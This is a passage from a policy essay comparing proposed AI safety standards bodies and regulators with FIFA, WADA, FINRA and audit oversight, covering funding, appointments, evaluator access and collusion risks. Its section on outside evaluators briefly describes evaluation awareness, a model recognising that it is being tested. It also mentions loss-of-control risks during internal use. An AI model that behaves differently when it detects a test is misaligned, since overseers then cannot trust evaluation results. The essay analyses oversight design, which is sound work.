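Hassabis said in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he wanted most board members to be independent, but his essay does not promise this. The lack of appeals also matters, because a company that fails a test needs somewhere to contest the result, and its critics may need somewhere to contest a pass. Thomas describes appeals in the most detail, but mentions them only for companies.

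### What exists in December 2026

The White House plan stalled in the summer. A draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan. 李 reported in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, that Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had publicly opposed the plan, and that the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

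Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already been discussing a joint body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for shared testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two companies. OpenAI traced the idea to Hassabis's proposal, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

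On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority would test models itself or leave that to CAISI. Possible leaders included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, though the group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

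The authority is not publicly known to have launched, and none of the three companies is known to have published a charter, membership list or penalties. No government has therefore agreed to supervise it. The latest detailed reports are from September.

The proposed body would have little in common with FINRA. It might also be funded by industry, but membership would not be compulsory and no government agency would supervise it. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* had argued in June that the world needed more than voluntary commitments. The companies can answer that they asked for federal oversight first and that Congress could take years to act. A voluntary body could also test its methods before a law made them binding.

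Without a law, however, it would have little power over a company that refused to join. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, are not expected to face its first assessments. Competitors who agree to delay their products also risk breaking antitrust law. Hassabis wants his proposed body to be able to coordinate a slowdown, which would probably require the antitrust exemption that Thomas asks Congress to grant.

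The existing bodies are weaker still. The Frontier Model Forum has no legal powers over its members. CAISI tests some models but is not a regulator. Outside evaluators get access to a model only if its developer agrees, usually under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

### How tightly a government should supervise

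Frazier doubts that a FINRA for AI can be both fast and accountable. If the government supervises loosely, a private organisation could decide which companies may sell their models, with billions of dollars at stake and no voter able to remove its leaders. Tight supervision would require approvals, appeals and written reasons for every important decision, making the private body as slow as the agency it was meant to improve on. He reads the SEC's growing control over FINRA since 1975 as evidence that governments drift towards tight supervision.

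Under the U.S. Constitution, courts generally let private bodies help regulate only if a public authority stays in charge. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded in 2024 that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the case. The ruling was preliminary and concerned only expulsion, so it did not affect most of FINRA's work. But a private body that blocked an AI model could hurt the developer as badly as expulsion hurts a brokerage.

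In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Morgan (2026), a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional because the people who enforce federal law there were not appointed as the Constitution requires for executive officers. Better supervision by the SEC would not answer this objection. FINRA still operates, so the argument is a legal risk to a similar AI regulator but not yet an established barrier.

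It also conflicts with Thomas's main reason for wanting a private board. Since the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. Thomas thinks a private non-profit board could resist party politics because the president could not remove its members, but Morgan objects to people wielding federal power beyond the president's control.

Thomas anticipated much of Frazier's criticism, which appeared two weeks later. He would let the supervisor order the SRO to write a rule by a deadline, and write its own if the SRO failed to produce an adequate one. To stop a political appointee from taking over, he would limit the subjects on which the supervisor could edit rules, require it to give public reasons for its actions and let courts settle disputes. He also points to FINRA's two tracks for new rules. Large revisions often take a few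 months, but minor ones take effect at once, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them.

The second track is probably fast enough for AI tests. Hassabis suggests updating the tests every quarter, so one that waited several months for approval would often be out of date before anyone used it. Under the second track, companies could use a test immediately, though it could still be reversed for about two of its first three months. Frazier's dilemma therefore applies less to technical updates than to decisions to block a model.

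If a model stays off the market until it passes review, a slow appeal costs its developer money but exposes nobody to the model. If the regulator acts only after release, delay can do more harm, and no regulator can recall an open model that people have already downloaded. Frazier asks Congress to set deadlines for review and to decide in advance whether a company may release a model with temporary safeguards while it appeals.

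Frazier mainly proposes splitting the work among several private bodies, each under an agency that already knows the subject. A body for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would set the thresholds and a minimum standard for all of them, and only public authorities could make the most coercive decisions final. This would give the public control over the decisions where companies have the most to lose. But a single model can pose all of these risks, so its developer might need several approvals. Frazier also names loss of control among the dangers of frontier AI, and no existing agency is clearly responsible for that.

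### Foreign developers and foreign governments

Most of these bodies would be national organisations with international effects. Thomas expects his SRO to have perhaps a dozen members. Foreign companies would have to follow its rules in the American market but would have no votes or board seats. He defends this exclusion by arguing that Congress would never let a Chinese company vote on American rules, that foreign staff could not get clearance for the most sensitive tests, and that foreign firms already list on American stock exchanges under rules they did not write.

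This arrangement is normal for a body that governs access to one market, but harder to defend for one meant to write the world's standards, as Google and Hassabis both want. Nguyen and colleagues expect allies in Europe and Asia to distrust a body funded by the American industry. They would reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups, and fund the writing of safety standards without industry money.

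Enforcement against foreign models would rely on American intermediaries. Thomas would bar cloud companies and resellers from offering a foreign model until the SRO had certified it. For open models, the supervisor would keep a register of cleared versions, and any business using one would have to declare that it had not weakened the safeguards. He admits that this would work better against companies than against determined individuals. Kahn points out that it would also miss models that a foreign government built for its own army.

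Google suggests agreements under which other countries would automatically accept models the FARO had verified. Thomas describes the idea as fully mutual, with each country testing its own companies' models and accepting the others' approvals. Mutual recognition would spare developers repeating tests in dozens of countries. It would also make each country depend on the weakest tester in the group, unless members could inspect one another's work and withdraw recognition.

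According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, a private body called the Appia Foundation will turn international standards into practical criteria that outside assessors can use, so that institutions in different countries can trust each other's results. Shared criteria would make mutual recognition easier but would not give anyone the right to inspect a model.

Private bodies already have a formal role in EU law. The AI Act leaves many technical details to CEN and CENELEC, private associations that write European standards, and Thomas notes that industry supplies most of the participants. Once the European Commission accepts a standard, regulators must presume that a company following it meets the matching legal requirement. If the associations fail to produce an adequate standard, the Commission can write its own specifications, which is roughly the public backstop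 that Thomas recommends. Private drafting is not always fast, and the standards missed their original deadline of April 2025.

Governments have begun to discuss broader arrangements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested an international forum around the G7 summit in June 2026, and SiliconANGLE (2026) identified enforcement as the unsolved problem, because outsiders can see little of what happens inside a data centre. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact is so far a proposed agreement between governments, and somebody would still have to carry out the independent checks.

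### Private expertise or public power

The most practical argument for a private body is that it could pay more than the government. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, far more than Congress lets civil servants earn. A private body could also borrow AI companies' specialists, who know how the models were trained and which tests are easy to cheat. And if every developer had to join, none would lose customers to rivals that spent less time on safety.

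Another argument for a stable private body with published procedures is that it could well be more predictable than the American government has recently been. When Anthropic released its model Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months, and the administration had replaced its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic.

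These arguments support a body outside the civil service more strongly than they support seats for the industry. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American auditors, is a private non-profit that is funded by fees and can pay its staff more than the government does. The SEC, not the audit firms, appoints its members. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give a public agency high pay, industry funding and faster procedures, but he thinks it never will.

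A public regulator would have more power than a voluntary body. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could, from its first day, block a dangerous model. A voluntary body has to persuade each company to submit a model, and the company with the most dangerous one may have the strongest reason to refuse. Voters can also punish a government whose regulator fails, though only crudely.

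A treaty body could have powers that neither an American agency nor a private body can have, because only states can agree to let inspectors into each other's data centres and limit what their own armies build. Such a treaty would probably take years to negotiate, and the countries whose programmes most need inspection could stay out. The American bodies could start sooner and might develop tests that treaty inspectors could later use, but they would have no authority over a foreign government's own models.

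## Which of these failures threaten an AI safety body, and which reforms would answer them

FIFA and the IOC had no supervisor, while most of the AI proposals include one. This difference is a good objection to comparing an AI safety body directly with FIFA, since no agency could have vetoed Infantino's investment plan or ordered Blatter to publish the Garcia report.

But hybrid and supervised bodies failed too. Governments held half of WADA's seats while it did nothing with Stepanov's evidence. A government had authorised the firm that certified PIP's implants. The SEC had overseen FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), for over fifty years when it found in 1996 that Nasdaq's dealers had too much influence over how the NASD policed them.

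The SEC made a difference afterwards by imposing 14 undertakings on NASD, which led to the public majority on FINRA's board. But on 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two seats, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). The audit committee would keep a public majority. FINRA argues that it gave up Nasdaq in 2006, which ended the conflict behind the 1996 case, and that professional staff control enforcement decisions. This is a fairly good answer to the Nasdaq problem, but brokers still pay for FINRA and still gain when it is lenient. No decision by the SEC is publicly known.

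Supervision therefore seems to make failures easier to repair without preventing them. This is consistent with the argument in Steele's (2026) *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. The objection is also a problem for the AI companies, because the authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would reportedly have no government supervisor, which makes it more like FIFA than FINRA in that respect.

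### The failure modes compared

No AI body with binding powers has operated yet, so the third column below is inference from published designs and laws. The claim that the reforms in the last column would work for AI is also an inference, because they come from other fields.

| Failure mode | Condition it needs | Do the AI designs meet it? | Reform with the best record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the easiest certifier | Firms pick among several private overseers | Yes under Illinois law and in Google's early audits; no if one compulsory body does the testing | Strict relicensing of certifiers, as with medical devices |
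| Funding by the regulated | An overseer loses income by being strict | Yes for evaluators on contract; partly for bodies funded by dues | Fees fixed by law, as for the board that inspects American auditors |
| Dependence on supplied information | The overseer sees only what the regulated party shows it | Yes, to some degree in every design | Insiders who can report safely, and authorities that can compel evidence |
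| Leaders who choose their overseers | People under scrutiny can replace those who scrutinise them | Probably for the companies' own authority; partly for Thomas's SRO | A separate unit with its own board, as in athletics |
| A home state with a stake | The state above the body gains from a particular result | Yes for every American design | Public power over appointments but not over single rules, as in accounting |
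| A large funder that can withhold money | One payer supplies a big share and is free to stop | Yes with voluntary dues; less with a levy | Compulsory payment by many firms, as at FINRA |
| Patronage | Many voters who depend on grants | Mostly no | A fixed limit on leaders' terms, as at the IOC |
| Collusion or walkout | A few members, each able to manage without the body | Yes | Compulsory membership under a supervisor, as at FINRA |

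### Choosing and paying the certifier

Who picks the overseer seems to matter more than who pays for it. Brokers fund FINRA but cannot switch to a more lenient regulator. Shoe companies help pay for drug tests on elite runners, yet the Athletics Integrity Unit still charged a world champion. But a bank could show a mortgage deal to three rating agencies and hire the one that offered the highest rating. These are only a few cases, and payment surely adds to the pressure on an overseer when the firm also chooses it.

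According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), outside evaluations of AI currently happen mostly when a developer agrees to one or commissions it, and the developer controls the terms either way.

New state laws leave this largely in place. From 2028, Illinois will require each large frontier developer to "annually retain a third party" for an independent audit (quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026), so the developer picks the auditor. The auditor must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies, but a lenient auditor could meet both conditions. California's SB 813, which became law in September 2026, lets evaluators earn a state designation but does not require developers to hire a designated evaluator.

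Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory pooled fund to keep developers from choosing or paying their evaluators directly. Developers would pay fees based on the expected work, and a separately governed administrator would assign and pay the evaluator. The proposal would also bar evaluators from selling advice to companies they assess, a rule adapted from American audit law. This rule could matter soon because Anthropic is already working with Accenture, a consultancy, as one of its evaluators.

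The pooled fund is probably the right reform, but it has little track record because the SEC never introduced the similar system proposed for credit ratings. Kalkar and colleagues point to a partial precedent in Britain, where the financial regulator can appoint a "skilled person" to review a firm at the firm's expense.

Europe's relicensing of device certifiers has a longer record, but it caused a shortage of certifiers. AI has few qualified evaluators, so if a regulator disqualified half of them in 2028, Illinois might not have enough auditors for its first year of audits.

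### What outside evaluators can see

Even an evaluator whom nobody can dismiss is of little use without access to the model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) observed that outside evaluators needed developers' permission to assess risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reported that by December 2025 most evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users, and that companies often updated their systems without letting outsiders reassess them.

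Even the favoured evaluators had little time. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that OpenAI gave no outside tester more than three weeks of continuous access before release, although some received versions without the usual safety filters. The type of access also matters because tests that examine only a model's outputs tend to miss risks, according to studies cited in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

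A test just before release may also come too late, because companies use new models internally first. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst loss-of-control risks arise during that period. Apollo tests models for a living and wants this kind of work, but its argument does not depend on that interest. The paper also raises the problem of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. PIP's staff could hide the cheap silicone because TÜV Rheinland announced its visits. Surprise inspections can solve that problem in a factory, but they do not solve it for a model that can recognise a test without being warned.

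Evaluators' access improved quickly in 2026. In March METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, piloted the first "embedded" assessment, in which evaluators work inside a company. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to its employees'. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

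OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged in September.

Independence has improved less than access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. METR is still better placed than Michael Garcia, who could not publish his FIFA report at all. Much will depend on how broadly Anthropic interprets "sensitive", and a neutral person could make that decision instead.

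In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no. Anthropic can revoke METR's authority, and METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The criticism seems too harsh about METR's ability to find problems, since an evaluator with friends at a company can still read its logs. But it is right about METR's lack of power. METR can supply information, but nothing in the announced arrangement lets it block a release, and Anthropic could end the arrangement after an unwelcome report.

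Evaluators whom developers have not invited are worse off. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that researchers who probe models risk losing access or receiving legal threats, and it cites calls for a legal safe harbour. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, describes assessments that developers arrange, choosing the timing and depth they expect to be most useful.

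A legal right of access would deal with much of this. However, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that evaluators could leak secrets and that helping them takes up company staff time. Kalkar and colleagues would let a company object to a request and offer other evidence, and a neutral arbitrator would make the final decision.

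Some companies will still withhold information, and the evaluator then has to decide how to score the gap. As the LessWrong post *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* explains, a company with bad results gains by hiding them if the evaluator makes its best guess, but if the evaluator marks the company down, outsiders can no longer read the score as an honest estimate of risk. Kalkar and colleagues recommend a separate verdict of "insufficient evidence", which avoids most of this problem provided that a model with that verdict cannot go on sale as if it had passed.

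Inspection rights alone would probably not be enough. Routine checks uncovered very few of the big sports scandals after 1998; insiders, reporters and the police uncovered most of them. An AI body therefore needs a safe way for company staff to contact it. Thomas proposes a committee of safety officers from all the developers that could contact the SRO's board directly. Some of these officers would hold an SRO licence they could take to another employer, which might make it easier for them to speak up.

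### Who appoints and removes the overseers

FIFA's Council removed its ethics chiefs in 2017 by not renominating them. An AI body could do the same unless its rules prevent it. The three companies planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI have reportedly drawn up the list of possible leaders themselves, and nobody has published rules for dismissing those leaders.

Governors of the SRO Thomas proposes would have more protection, because they would serve staggered terms of more than four years and only the board could remove them. These rules would do less to protect a governor from colleagues, because a majority of the board could remove an awkward member, much as the FIA removed two members of its audit committee. Requiring the board to state a serious cause, and allowing the governor to appeal to a court, would reduce that risk.

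Limiting overseers to a single term would also help. FIFA's Council could not have used renewal against overseers who were ineligible for it. None of the bodies examined here is a good test of this idea, so the case for it relies more on logic than on evidence.

The best evidence supports the athletics model, in which a separate unit with its own board investigates and brings charges, and a different tribunal judges them. Thomas separates enforcement staff from the technical staff who design the tests, but appeals in contested cases would still go to the board, which includes developers. Excluding industry governors from those appeals would bring his design closer to the athletics model. The appeals would lose some expertise, but the remaining governors could get it from witnesses.

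Nguyen and colleagues report concerns about "composition drift" at FINRA, where shifting conflicts of interest among the public's representatives can move the board away from public priorities. On an AI safety body, a former executive of an AI developer might count as independent after a few years, and an academic might hope for a job at one of the companies. A more direct danger is that an industry can ask for its majority back, as FINRA's request to the SEC shows. Congress could guard against that by requiring an independent majority by statute, so that changing it would take a public vote in Congress.

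### A home state with a stake in the result

The United States would supervise most of the proposed bodies, but it also wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones, and its armed forces and agencies are potential customers for the models. An honest test that delayed an American model by three months could conflict with both interests.

This conflict has arisen at WADA with both China and the United States. A Chinese vice-minister on its board raised the swimmers' case with its director general, and an American official lobbied against more independent testing before the Los Angeles Games. Neither intervention is known to have changed a result. An AI body would have fewer governments to balance each other, and in the purely American designs it would have only one.

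Political pressure could also make the rules stricter than the evidence supports. A president who disliked a company could push the supervisor to find its models unsafe. Thomas relies on the private board and the courts to resist such pressure.

The accounting standard-setters offer the most useful precedent. Their Monitoring Board approves trustees but cannot rewrite a standard. Under a similar arrangement for AI, a government could reject an unsuitable governor or demand a rule on a subject but could not quietly change one company's test result. The precedent is less useful in an emergency, because an accounting board can take a month to consult, whereas a government that believes a model could help someone build a weapon will not wait. The supervisor should probably then be able to block a release immediately, as long as it gives written reasons soon afterwards and a court can review them.

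### When one of five members leaves

Suppose five developers each pay $20 million a year to a voluntary safety body with a budget of $100 million. If one leaves, the body loses a fifth of its revenue, more than twice the share of WADA's budget that the United States is withholding. The other four would each have to pay $25 million to restore the budget. If a second developer left, the remaining three would each have to pay about $33 million, so every departure gives the others another reason to leave.

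A company whose model has just failed a test might get the test reconsidered just by hinting that it is reviewing its membership. If the company left, the body would lose its money and authority over its models.

Thomas's alternative is a levy on firms that sell computing power. If those firms sold $200 billion of computing a year, a levy of 0.05 per cent would raise the same $100 million. If they passed on the full cost, a developer that spent $10 billion on computing would bear about $5 million of it, and could avoid paying only by buying less computing.

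The levy would move part of the problem to the companies that sell computing. If one cloud company had 30 per cent of the market, it would supply $30 million, a larger share than any developer paid in dues. Google sells computing and develops frontier models, so it would be on both sides. A developer with its own data centres might buy little computing, so the levy would have to count what companies supply to themselves. Congress would also have to pass the levy.

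| Arrangement | If one of five developers walks out | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal voluntary dues | The body loses $20 million and its authority over that developer | Nearly everything |
| Money paid in advance into a trust | The budget holds until the trust runs low | The next round of payments |
| Dues required by law | The developer still owes $20 million | The law, and the finances of five firms |
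| Levy on computing | The levy continues while the developer buys computing | Large sellers, and computing bought abroad |
| Money from Congress | The budget does not change | Every later budget vote |

The trust has a precedent in Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Meta set up the board with an irrevocable trust that initially received $130 million over six years. Trustees must agree before a board member's contract can end. Meta cannot take the money back, but the board still depends on Meta for more. Payment several years in advance is perhaps the best protection available to a body without a statute, such as the one the three companies are planning.

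Public funding can also leave a body dependent on a large funder. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that the SEC wants to take over a database of securities trades that 29 exchanges and associations now run, and to replace the industry's money with funds from Congress. Having a supervisor that can take over a failing function is a strength of the FINRA model, but the database would then depend on Congress, which could withhold the money.

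Of these arrangements, a levy or dues fixed by law would do most to protect an AI body's budget. Thomas wants the statute to set a minimum and maximum levy as a percentage of spending on computing. The minimum is particularly important because a later Congress that wanted to weaken the body quietly would find it easier to cut an adjustable rate than to repeal the law.

### Why collusion is a greater risk than patronage

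Patronage worked at FIFA because the leadership controlled money that many small voting members badly needed. A frontier developer that spends billions on computing is unlikely to sell its vote for a $1 million grant. The head of an AI body with five or ten members also has no large group of dependent voters to cultivate.

Patronage could return among the evaluators. If a central fund assigned all the work, a small testing firm might get most of its income from that fund and hesitate to criticise it. The risk would be greater if evaluators helped choose the fund's managers. Published rules for assigning work would help. So would keeping grant-making, contracting and decisions about who qualifies as an evaluator separate from one another, as Kalkar and colleagues propose.

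One advantage of a small membership is that it gives developers much more reason than football associations to monitor how their body's leaders spend money. If a $1 million investigation recovered $5 million for five members instead of 200, each would get back $1 million, so a member that paid the whole cost would break even.

The same small number makes it easier for the companies to agree on something that harms outsiders. Without any bribery, five companies could settle on a test that all their current models pass, or set the membership threshold so that a new competitor faces heavy costs. Thomas expects rivalry to prevent this, because each rule burdens some members more than others and somebody will always want it enforced. That is plausible for a biology test that one company's model is likely to fail, but less plausible for a rule that burdens them all about equally, such as a two-month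 delay before every release, which they would all prefer to avoid.

An independent majority and a supervisor that can write its own rules are the best available answers to collusion. Congress could also limit any antitrust exemption to safety matters and require an outside official to attend meetings where companies discuss delays. This conclusion is also an inference, because FINRA has thousands of members and its record is weak evidence of how five giant companies would behave.

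Whether members walk out depends on what they would lose by leaving. The IOC could replace boxing's federation because boxers had no other route to the Olympics. A voluntary AI body has no similar control over access to the market, so a developer could leave and keep selling its models. Until a law makes membership compulsory, governments could use their purchasing to give developers some reason to stay. Thomas suggests that federal agencies buy only from developers that follow approved standards. Connecticut is piloting a milder incentive that lets verified companies use their verification as supporting evidence in civil cases. A company with enough private customers could ignore both incentives.

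### Where the comparison breaks down

Sports bodies could usually correct a mistake eventually. Pechstein waited years for a fairer procedure, and Diarra for a ruling on transfers, but the courts still had a live dispute to decide. A model that helps somebody release a dangerous virus could do its damage within weeks. Reputational damage, lawsuits and budget cuts all come after the harm, so an AI safety body needs more power to prevent harm than most sports reformers asked for.

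It is critical how much evidence an AI safety body needs before it can act. Kalkar and colleagues report that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress would allow government action only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. A high threshold protects companies from arbitrary bans, but it can also prevent action when the evidence is uncertain. WADA closed the Chinese swimmers' case because it could not disprove an innocent explanation. For the most dangerous capabilities, it would be safer to make the developer show that its safeguards work, as the anti-doping code makes an athlete explain a positive test.

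A safety body may also have excellent reasons to keep some findings secret, such as a method for attacking a power grid, whereas FIFA had no good reason to keep the Garcia report secret for more than two years. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the body's findings could be national security assets and that it would become a leading target for spies. Intelligence agencies might then gain so much control over it that the public would learn almost nothing.

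Kalkar and colleagues propose publishing in tiers. The company and the oversight body would see the full report, and the public would get a statement of what the evaluator tested, what it concluded and what it could not assess. The public would still have to take the conclusion on trust. Adding a second evaluator with the same access and no ties to the first would make that trust more reasonable, but it would also double part of the cost, so it probably makes sense only for the most serious tests.

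Membership rules cannot control models with downloadable weights, because nobody can bar every copy of a file the way FIFA can bar a player from every official match in the world. Thomas would leave businesses that deploy such models to the supervisor and its register, but that would do little about a private user with enough hardware to run one. The time to check a model is before its developer publishes the weights, which requires another government's help if the developer is abroad.

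AI safety rules also go out of date much faster than the rules of a sport. A test of hacking ability may be too easy by the time the next model is released, while football's offside law can stay the same for years. Thomas worries that an SRO would write one set of rules to satisfy the statute and then stop, so he wants the supervisor to be able to set deadlines. Certificates go out of date too, because if a developer releases a new version every two months, a yearly audit that examines one version misses five others. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore limit each finding to a particular version and use, and require a new review when either changes substantially.

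An AI body might find it easier than its counterparts in sport to recheck past tests. Once Moscow's laboratory had destroyed its samples, nobody could recreate them, whereas a second evaluator can run the same test on an exact copy of a model years later. This would require developers to keep a secure copy of every version they release or use internally, along with the settings used in the original test. An AI body could make this one of its first rules, since it needs no agreement about which risks are serious or what score counts as a pass.
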